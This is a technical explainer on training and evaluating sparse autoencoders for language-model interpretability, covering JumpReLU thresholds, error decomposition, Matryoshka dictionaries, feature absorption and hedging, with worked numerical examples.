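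### Training a threshold with JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, θ, and learns it during training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of active latents on the token. Each active latent adds λ to the loss however strongly it fires, so the penalty doesn't favor smaller nonzero activations. If a latent is perpendicular to the others, switching it off lowers the penalty by λ and raises the squared error by z². The latent should be active when z² exceeds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. The threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to a λ of 0.25.

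Ordinary gradient descent can't learn this threshold because the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a latent's pre-activations on five tokens are 0.2, 0.47, 0.52, 1.2 and 3.0. If θ moves to 0.51, the latent is still active on the same three tokens with the same values, so the loss doesn't change. The loss changes only when θ passes one of the five values, and then it jumps.

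Rajamanoharan and colleagues got around this by considering the average loss over all text instead of the loss on a batch. Pre-activations vary continuously across text, so a slightly higher threshold always switches the latent off on a small share of tokens, and the average loss changes smoothly. Its slope is

(average of I over tokens where z = θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂), d is the latent's direction, and p(θ) measures how common pre-activations at the threshold are. The average of I is the squared error that the SAE would add by switching off a latent that has just reached its threshold, and λ is the penalty it would save. If the added error exceeds the saving, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold.

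A batch will contain almost no tokens with z exactly equal to θ, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the tokens near it. For a batch of N tokens, their estimate of the slope is

1/(Nε) × sum over tokens of (I − λ) K((z − θ)/ε)

K is the kernel, a function that determines how much weight each token gets, and ε is the bandwidth, which sets how close to the threshold a token must be to count. They used a rectangular kernel, which gives full weight to tokens within ε/2 of the threshold and none to the rest. Triangular and Gaussian kernels worked about as well.

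We can apply the estimate to the same five tokens with λ = 0.25 and an unrealistically large bandwidth of 0.1. Only the tokens at 0.47 and 0.52 are close enough to the threshold of 0.5 to count. At 0.47 the latent is off, so the error along its direction is 0.47 and I is 2 × 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.47. At 0.52 the latent is on, so the error along its direction and I are both zero. The sum is (0.47 − 0.25) + (0 − 0.25) = −0.03. Dividing by Nε = 0.5 gives a slope of −0.06, so training raises the threshold slightly. We would expect a small adjustment, since 0.5 is already the best threshold for this penalty.

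In practice, this estimate comes from a straight-through estimator, a standard method for training through functions that have no useful gradient. The SAE computes its output with the true jump. When computing gradients, the training software replaces the true derivatives with respect to θ with −(θ/ε)K for JumpReLU and −(1/ε)K for the step function that counts active latents. Together, these substitutes produce exactly the estimate above.

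Lieberum and colleagues, who used JumpReLU for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, explain that a large bandwidth gives steady but biased estimates, and the SAE becomes sparse but reconstructs somewhat less accurately. A very small bandwidth gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds don't train and the SAE doesn't become sparse. Both groups chose 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

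The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder's other parameters and the decoder learn from squared error alone, as in a TopK SAE. JumpReLU needs no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. However, researchers can't set L0 directly and have to find a λ that produces the L0 they want. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the penalty with λ(‖h‖₀/target − 1)², which brought L0 close to the target with a similar trade-off between sparsity and loss.

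### JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the three designs on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three sites per layer. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, and all had converged by then. They mainly measured how much inserting each SAE increased CE loss, and plotted this against L0.

JumpReLU SAEs raised the loss less than Gated SAEs did at every level of sparsity. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over existing methods and say part of its appeal is that it trains more efficiently than TopK, which has to partly sort the pre-activations on every token. Their results all come from one language model, though they mention similar preliminary results on the smaller Pythia models.

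The improvement over Gated SAEs had a possible drawback. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of them as TopK SAEs, or fewer. Such latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 of 131,000 latents. If 79 latents each fired on exactly 10% of tokens, they would supply about 8 of the active latents on an average token. All the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so this small group could contribute noticeably to the reconstruction.

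Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could discourage high-frequency latents in JumpReLU SAEs, but they didn't test this. They said it might also push the loss increase back towards that of Gated SAEs, which may already be near the lowest possible without such latents. If so, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs achieve better fidelity than Gated SAEs by accepting some lower-quality latents. Which SAEs have more high-frequency latents also depends on the cutoff. When they counted latents that fired on over 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

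Typical latents seemed about equally interpretable in all three designs. Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and the ratings were similar across designs. In an automated test, a language model described each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. Average scores differed slightly between designs, but scores varied much more within each design. The human study covered only five latents from each SAE, so it probably included no high-frequency ones and can't rule out a problem confined to them.

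Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU evaluation used the SAEs closest to a target L0, and so compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity. This is a fair concern about the human ratings, which covered the SAEs nearest to L0s of 20, 75 and 150. It matters less for the loss comparison, which used whole curves of loss against L0.

### Does the loss increase fall along with the MSE?

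TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all train on MSE, so the simplest explanation for their smaller CE loss increases is that their reconstruction errors are smaller. If error size were the only factor, then at equal L0 a design with lower MSE would always have a smaller CE loss increase, and designs with equal MSE would have equal increases. Two of the 2024 papers report enough data to test these predictions.

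| Model | Comparison | Lower MSE | Smaller CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | TopK and ReLU | TopK | TopK |
| GPT-2 small | TopK and Gated | about equal | TopK |
| GPT-2 small | BatchTopK and JumpReLU | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK and TopK | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Gemma 2 2B, L0 about 16 | BatchTopK and JumpReLU | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Gemma 2 2B, L0 about 32 and 64 | BatchTopK and JumpReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |

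The rows that involve ReLU or Gated SAEs come from Gao and colleagues, and the others from Bussmann and colleagues. In most rows, lower MSE comes with a smaller loss increase, but the exceptions show that MSE isn't the only thing that affects the loss.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK's advantage over earlier designs was larger in the model's loss than in MSE. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs also raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions and the same MSE, although they were not trained to do so. The team saw the same pattern on GPT-4 but was less confident in those runs.

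Shrinkage could explain part of it. In the earlier example, the L1-trained SAE's error is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and two of its four entries lie along the two most active latents. TopK's error is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2) and lies entirely along latents that were nearly inactive. If the output is more sensitive to the directions of strongly active latents, the L1 error affects the output more per unit of squared error. But shrinkage can't explain TopK's advantage over Gated SAEs, which also avoid most of it. That advantage is somewhat uncertain, because Gao and colleagues measured MSE on SAEs with 32,768 latents and loss on SAEs with 131,072.

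The last row of the table is stronger evidence against relying on MSE. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU SAEs at every L0, but damaged the model's predictions more at the two higher L0 values. Some of the error BatchTopK removed must have mattered less than the error it left. Bussmann and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They tested only one layer and one dictionary size on this model, and tuned the JumpReLU penalty to match L0 only approximately, so a small difference in loss could have other causes. On the smaller GPT-2, BatchTopK was better on both measures.

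Gao and colleagues found another mismatch when they allowed trained TopK SAEs more active latents than in training. Slightly more latents improved the MSE, but many more made it much worse, because the SAE had adapted to one value of k. The model's loss worsened less than the MSE did. Training on both k and 4k, with the loss for 4k weighted by 1/8, prevented the sharp rise in MSE but slightly increased the MSE at the original k.

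MSE can still be a useful training target, since moving from L1-trained ReLU SAEs to TopK considerably improved both measures. But training on MSE can't distinguish between two errors of equal size, so researchers learn only after training whether a new activation function leaves a less harmful error, and the benefit may not recur on the next model. Training on the output KL would reward the less harmful error directly. Karvonen's later method does this by fine-tuning TopK SAEs already trained on MSE.

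To see how much the active latents matter to the output, Rajamanoharan and colleagues weighted each latent's activation by its estimated effect on the model's score for the correct next token, then measured how evenly these effects were spread over the active latents. In all three designs, the effects became more even as L0 rose, most of all in TopK SAEs. They warn against drawing conclusions about the quality of the latents from this. The measure also doesn't capture functional error, because it covers only active latents and so can't detect an important component that the SAE has left out.

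### How the designs compare now

The 2024 comparisons used different models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, and each paper compared its own design with the author's versions of the others. SAEBench is a better guide to their present standing. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with up to 65,000 latents, and varied L0 from about 20 to several hundred. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 below 100, they ranked the designs by loss recovered as follows, from best to worst:

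1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries
6. P-anneal, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training
7. ReLU with an L1 penalty

All the SAEs here use the same layer of the same model, so they share the same two reference losses, and ranking them by raw CE loss increase would give the same order. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly vanished, and only P-anneal and ReLU were still clearly worse.

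The evidence therefore still favors replacing the plain L1 penalty, but the ranking of the newer designs is less certain. SAEBench ranks TopK ahead of JumpReLU, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU equal or slightly better on the larger Gemma 2 9B. SAEBench also ranks BatchTopK ahead of JumpReLU at low L0, but Bussmann and colleagues found JumpReLU better at an L0 of 32 and 64, on the same layer of the same model. Training length may be part of the reason. SAEBench trained its SAEs on a sixteenth as many tokens as the JumpReLU paper did, and a JumpReLU threshold is updated only by the few tokens that fall within its narrow window. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

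BatchTopK's convenience may matter more than these small differences, because researchers can set L0 in advance and the finished SAE can still use more latents on some tokens than on others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features that last over many tokens, uses BatchTopK for every SAE and switches to a fixed threshold after training, as Bussmann and colleagues did.

Besides having lower error, the newer designs did at least as well as ReLU SAEs on most of SAEBench's tests of the latents themselves. All of them had less feature absorption than ReLU SAEs and did better on RAVEL's test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others. ReLU SAEs had the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent, but only at an L0 above 200, where researchers seldom use SAEs.

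The trade-off appears when researchers use larger dictionaries to reduce the error further. As Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally improved in every design. But absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a narrower latent activates instead, got worse in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Enlarging one of these SAEs to make it more faithful to the model's predictions may therefore make the descriptions of its latents less reliable.

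## Which part of the error survives in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

Widening a TopK or JumpReLU SAE lowers its error, but Gao and colleagues' scaling formula includes a constant term that no dictionary size removes. The formula doesn't show whether this remaining error affects the model's predictions. To study the remaining error, Engels and colleagues split each SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the rest. In the middle layers of the Gemma models they tested, wider dictionaries shrank only the predictable part. The rest stayed about the same size and damaged the model's predictions roughly as much as its size would suggest.

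### Splitting the error with a regression

Engels and colleagues used SAEs that other teams had already released: the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the TopK SAEs of Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations on about 247,000 tokens, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of these tokens, they fitted the matrix B and bias c that best predict the reconstruction error e from the activation x:

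e ≈ Bx + c

The linear error is the prediction Bx + c, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, e − (Bx + c). The fit was scored on the other 97,000 tokens.

When an SAE lacks a latent for a feature, the resulting error is linear in the activation. If the feature's direction d has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, multiplying the activation by ddᵀ gives the missing piece exactly on every token. Errors in a latent the SAE does have are harder to predict linearly. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 drops pre-activations of 0.2 and 0.47 but keeps 0.52, 1.2 and 3.0, so the errors along its direction are 0.2, 0.47, 0, 0 and 0. The best linear fit from pre-activation to error explains only about 24% of the variance in these errors.

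Across the released SAEs, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. It explained less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0.

Rescaling x could explain only part of this success. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and a matrix that multiplied x by a small constant would correct their length. But the error predicted by such a matrix would point in the same direction as x, and the predicted error's measured cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5. The short reconstructions also aren't necessarily a sign of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. If an SAE misses a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and has 20% of the activation's squared length, its reconstruction will be about 10% too short even if it gets everything else right.

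### What a wider dictionary removes

To compare SAEs of different sizes, Engels and colleagues computed the variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction. This nonlinear FVU is approximately

nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the error's variance that the regression explains. These invented numbers show the pattern they found in middle layers:

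| SAE | FVU | R² | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wide | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The wide SAE has a third less error, but all of the improvement is in the linear part.

At two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but it fell when L0 increased. At the four earlier and later layers also tested, it fell somewhat with dictionary width, though Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. The flat trend therefore may not hold outside the middle layers.

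For layer 20, Engels and colleagues also extrapolated to larger SAEs by fitting a horizontal line to the nonlinear error and a power law with a constant term to the total error. The fitted total levelled off above the horizontal line, which suggests that even an extremely wide SAE would leave some linear error. The extrapolation assumes that both trends continue well beyond the SAE sizes they studied.

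### Large SAEs fail on the same tokens as small ones

The size of the error is easier to predict than its direction. Engels and colleagues report that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Their results vary more by layer, with lower values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, activation length or the model's loss, did much worse than the probe except in the earliest layers, where token identity did better.

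They then tried to predict a large SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on the same token by a single constant, fitted to all tokens at once. The predictions were good for all the pairs they tried at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though somewhat less good when the two SAEs were very different in size. When they split the errors on a sample of tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank with width and the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same, the same pattern as in the averages.

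A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to predict where a larger one will do badly, without training the larger one. Text unlike the training data is one likely case. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which used an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, found that such inputs activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors.

### What the two parts might contain

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which no small set of directions can capture. An SAE's error then has three sources:

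e = features without a latent + dense component + introduced error

Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the directions or strengths of its learned features slightly wrong. The hypothesis is that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. This would explain the flat trend, since adding latents reduces the number of missing features but doesn't correct the existing latents.

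To test whether the regression could separate these sources, they needed activations with known features, so they used an SAE's own reconstructions. They passed these through the SAE again with some latents turned off. They added random noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and to the output to simulate introduced error. The regression's estimates of the two quantities correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90.

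The method failed when Engels and colleagues built the stand-in activations from random directions instead. Even without noise, when missing features were the only source of error, the linear prediction couldn't fully account for the error. This is probably because the experiment packed 100,000 directions into 4,000 dimensions, so the directions overlapped and a linear map couldn't read one feature without picking up traces of others. Real features overlap too, so some of the error classified as nonlinear may come from ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues accept that the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error.

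Two further experiments support the view that the linear and nonlinear errors really differ. One reused the probe that predicts squared length. If an activation contains perpendicular features with fixed strengths of 2 and 3, its squared length is 4, 9 or 13 depending on which are present, and a probe with weights of 2 and 3 along those directions outputs exactly these values. Sums of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore have predictable squared lengths. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the linear error was noticeably more predictable than that of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer such features.

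In the other experiment, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE, chosen because its two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. In an automated test, the latents trained on linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable than those trained on nonlinear error. Both differences are modest, and the SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, so that part probably isn't structureless noise.

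### How much each part raises the loss

For the model's predictions, it matters less what the nonlinear error contains than how much damage it does. Engels and colleagues measured this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

1. Replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ and record the CE loss increase.
2. Replace x with x̂ plus the linear error, and measure how much of the increase disappears.
3. Do the same with x̂ plus the nonlinear error.
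4. Compare both recoveries with what the size of each part would predict.

Each part of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps slightly more harmful than that. If an SAE raised the loss by 0.2 nats and its error were half linear and half nonlinear, restoring either half would reduce the loss by about 0.1 nats.

This makes it unlikely that the error surviving in wide SAEs is noise that doesn't affect the model's output. It also gives no sign that this error is unusually destructive. However, the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

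The regression that splits the error minimizes squared distance, as SAE training does, and doesn't use the model's output. Both parts can therefore mix error along directions that strongly affect the output with error along directions that barely do.

### Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one step and may select a poor combination. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower search that repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the remaining error and readjusts the activations. They kept the decoder frozen and used exactly as many latents on each token as the encoder had.

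The search cut total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. The encoder's mistakes therefore seem to cause little of the nonlinear error, although a greedy search may not find the best combination of latents. If the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, the more likely causes are inaccurate decoder directions and the limit on active latents. The second cause would fit the finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises.

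The other attempt used information from earlier in the model. Engels and colleagues took SAE reconstructions of the three components that add up to a layer's residual stream (the previous residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks) and used each reconstruction to predict the SAE's error on their sum. These reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The SAE's reconstruction of the sum predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting that same reconstruction.

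These predictions don't improve the SAE itself, but they can attribute a little of its error to known latents elsewhere. *ReSAE* uses the same dependence between layers during training by removing the component that an earlier layer predicts. Its advantage in the model's loss held at every sparsity when each SAE received the original activation. When replacements at earlier layers had already changed the activations, the advantage appeared only with 160 or more active latents.

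### Later tests of what the error contains

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same regression. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance, and less of their remaining error was linear. Narrowing the training text had much the same effect as widening the dictionary, because the SAE could use its latents for medical features that a general SAE would miss.

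O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. They also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which is harder to reconcile with that description. Nonlinear FVU is a fraction of the activation's variance, so a higher value would mean more nonlinear error overall, not just a larger share of a smaller error.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that fire on a large share of tokens in an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing the subspace that these latents span and training a new SAE produced far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents did not. Dense latents therefore seem to represent a dense subspace that is already in the residual stream, rather than being an artifact of SAE training.

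Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for such content. Deng, Jin and colleagues tried something close to this in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They added a 24-dimensional linear bottleneck alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the component that the bottleneck had absorbed multiplied the model's CE loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions along which activations vary most multiplied it by only 2.8. The two subspaces are nearly identical geometrically, so small differences in direction evidently have a large effect on the loss here. A linear bottleneck can't represent nonlinear error directly, but it may free some active latents to represent the rest of the activation.

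A rival explanation is that SAE errors carry intermediate steps of the model's computation. In *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a team from the AI Safety Camp research programme studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate …". They replaced the SAE errors at nearly all layers with their averages, which reduced the model's performance to 0.13, where 1 is normal. Restoring the correct values of about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The team suggests that errors in earlier layers hold partly computed versions of those later features, spread over several layers.

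The errors could equally contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, and the team treats its results as preliminary. The team also didn't separate linear from nonlinear error. A commenter on the post points out that if only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might help simply by keeping activations within the range that later layers can handle. The team replied that this wouldn't easily explain why errors taken from a different sentence pushed the model towards that sentence's verb form.

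### Implications for training objectives

If the middle-layer trend holds, widening an MSE-trained SAE at a fixed L0 can remove at most the damage caused by linear error. Raising L0 also reduces the nonlinear error, but researchers then have more latents to interpret on every token.

Training an SAE to preserve the model's output wouldn't necessarily reduce one part of the error more than the other, since both do damage in proportion to their size. It could still help by changing the directions of the error within each part. Any directions that the SAE consistently leaves out because they barely affect the output should show up as linear error. We might therefore expect its error to be larger and more linear than a local SAE's, but less harmful for its size. But if the nonlinear error did as much damage as before, the new objective wouldn't have fixed the part that is harder to reduce.

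Nobody appears to have published this decomposition for SAEs trained on output KL or for SAEs with nested dictionaries. Nested SAEs would be easier to test because Gemma Scope 2 provides JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional Matryoshka loss for five sizes of Gemma 3, including dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 latents (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). Running the regression on both widths at a similar L0 would show whether nested training changes the flat trend in nonlinear error.

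## Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are trained as several dictionaries of increasing size, each nested inside the next, to prevent the absorption that gets worse as ordinary SAEs grow. On Gemma 2 2B, they cut a standard absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05. But they reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than comparable ordinary SAEs, and they raise the model's loss by about as much as those SAEs do or slightly more.

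### Why sparsity rewards absorption

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) identified the problem by testing many SAEs on recognising a token's first letter, a task with known answers. Latents that seemed to stand for a letter failed to fire on some words beginning with it. Changing the SAE's width or sparsity wasn't enough to fix this.

Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a "comma" feature (the child) appears only together with a "punctuation" feature (the parent). Suppose their directions, c and p, are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation on a comma is then x = p + c, and on any other punctuation mark it is p alone. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both kinds of token perfectly in two ways:

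| Latents | Active on a comma | Sum of activations on a comma | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One for p that is silent on commas, and one for p + c | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent's direction must have length 1, so the direction is (p + c)/√2 and the latent fires at √2, or about 1.41. Merging therefore reduces both the L0 and the L1 penalty. In a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, merging frees an active latent to reconstruct something else.

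Absorption causes no functional error in this example, because both SAEs reconstruct x exactly and inserting either one would leave the model's predictions unchanged. But it makes the parent latent misleading. Someone who reads that latent as "punctuation" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat commas as punctuation, and someone who switches it off to remove the concept would leave the concept in place on commas. Merging also frees latents to reduce error elsewhere, so a method that prevents merging will usually reconstruct activations less well.

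### The nested loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted an earlier method for training embeddings whose leading entries are useful on their own. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of dictionary sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the whole dictionary. The loss adds up one squared error for each size:

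loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents and the decoder's bias. The encoder computes the latent activations once, and all the nested reconstructions share them. As in TopK training, an auxiliary loss revives dead latents.

In the comma example, take dictionary sizes of 1 and 2 and let the parent latent come first. On a comma, the errors are:

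| | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent latent is silent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On a comma, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires, because only c is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because p is missing too. An ordinary SAE trains only on the error with both latents, which is zero either way, so nothing offsets the reward for merging. Under the nested loss, merging adds 1 to the error on every comma, so it lowers the total loss only if the freed latent reduces the rest of the loss by more than that.

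This protects a parent only if some dictionary includes it without the child. Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment used dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so more than half of the latents belonged only to the largest dictionary. If a parent and its child are both among those latents, every term of the loss includes either both or neither, so merging them incurs no extra penalty.

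### Less absorption in artificial data and language models

Bussmann and colleagues first generated artificial activations from a tree of features in which a child could appear only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with exactly as many latents as features still showed absorption, with parent latents that stopped firing whenever a child was active. A shortage of latents therefore wasn't the cause. In the nested SAE, the parent latents kept firing and the decoder directions closely matched the true feature directions.

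The same pattern appeared in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

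For the larger test, they trained nested BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEBench's ordinary SAEs, which had the same training data. The absorption test again uses first letters:

1. Train a linear probe on the original activations to recognise each first letter.
2. Find the SAE latents that best identify the same letter.
3. Look for tokens on which the probe is right but those latents are silent, while another latent pointing along the probe's direction fires instead.

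At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested SAEs also outperformed BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at every L0, and all six ordinary designs at low L0. Their automated interpretability scores were similar to BatchTopK's. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nearly all of the nested SAEs' scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

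The nested SAEs' latents also overlapped less than BatchTopK's. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on each SAE's decoder directions to measure how much of their variance a few shared components could explain. For the largest dictionaries in this test, the components explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for the nested SAE.

Some of the largest gains were on two tests of concept removal, SCR and TPP, which Chanin advised against using after a later audit of SAEBench. The absorption result is more secure because other researchers reproduced it. The early forum version of *Feature Hedging* (2025), discussed below, compared nested and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 32,000 latents, each trained with five random seeds. The nested SAEs had much less absorption and did better on sparse probing, while automated interpretability scores were too noisy to distinguish the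 two designs. But the absorption test covers only spelling, so it can't establish that nesting protects other general features equally well.

The benefit also didn't appear in every model. On small models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features an SAE should find, nested SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at an L0 above 150. Bussmann and colleagues give less weight to this result because activations in the chess model have only 512 dimensions, and an L0 of 150 is a large share of that.

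### Reconstruction and the model's loss

The nested SAE explains 70% of the variance instead of 72%, so its squared error is about 7% larger. But at higher L0, Bussmann and colleagues found that nested and BatchTopK SAEs raised the model's CE loss by similar amounts, even though the nested SAEs still reconstructed the activations slightly less well. They suggest that nested SAEs may learn features that better match the model's own representations.

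If so, the errors of nested SAEs would do less damage for their size, but a similar CE loss is weak evidence for this. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE at the same layer of the same model raises the CE loss by 0.11 nats, from 2.94 to 3.05, according to Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. If damage is roughly proportional to the size of the error, as Engels and colleagues found, an error 7% larger should add less than 0.01 nats to an increase like this one, which would be hard to see on a plot of loss against L0.

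At low L0, nested SAEs recover less of the loss than most of the other designs in SAEBench, ranking fifth of seven. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the paper by Bussmann and colleagues, so the benchmark isn't an independent check, but that gives little reason to doubt a result unfavourable to their own design.

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the nested loss itself, using SAEs with 65,000 latents and a shorter training run of 200 million tokens. Compared with five dictionaries of equal weight, the changes had these effects:

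| Change to the nested loss | Absorption | Fidelity to the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Give more weight to dictionaries that add more latents | worse | better, close to BatchTopK |
| Use three dictionaries | worse | better |
| Use ten dictionaries | slightly better | much worse |
| Stop the larger dictionaries' errors from training the smaller ones' latents | better at low L0 | worse |

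In all four cases, absorption improved when fidelity worsened, and vice versa. Adjusting the nested loss therefore trades better-separated features against lower functional error, and no setting in this experiment improved both. Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights because the gap in CE loss closed with longer training, more active latents and larger dictionaries. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE.

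A researcher can also keep only the smaller dictionaries of a trained nested SAE to get a shorter list of general latents, but this reduces fidelity more. Bussmann and colleagues compared each nested dictionary with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and similar L0, and the gap in CE loss was widest for the smallest dictionaries.

### Feature hedging

The smallest dictionary in a nested SAE has to reconstruct every activation with few latents, as a narrow SAE would. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that this causes a different fault, which they call hedging. When an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated feature, it mixes some of the missing feature into the latent it has.

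We can see why by giving the comma example a single latent. Suppose the parent p appears alone on 20% of tokens and with its child c on another 5%, and the remaining activations are zero. The latent could point exactly along p, or it could tilt towards c:

| Direction of the latent | Squared error on p | Squared error on p + c | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly p | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
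| Tilted 13° towards c | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

The tilted latent has a small error on many tokens but avoids a large one on a few. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the tilt lowers MSE, which is lowest at 13° for these frequencies. At that angle, the latent's component along c is about a quarter of its component along p. Chanin and colleagues found the same ratio when they trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these frequencies.

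A sparsity penalty can't correct the latent's tilt toward the child feature, because the child never appears without its parent and so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often. When two features were loosely correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty removed the hedging. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the feature that had no latent, and the penalty again made no difference. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned both kinds of pair correctly, so hedging requires an SAE that is too narrow.

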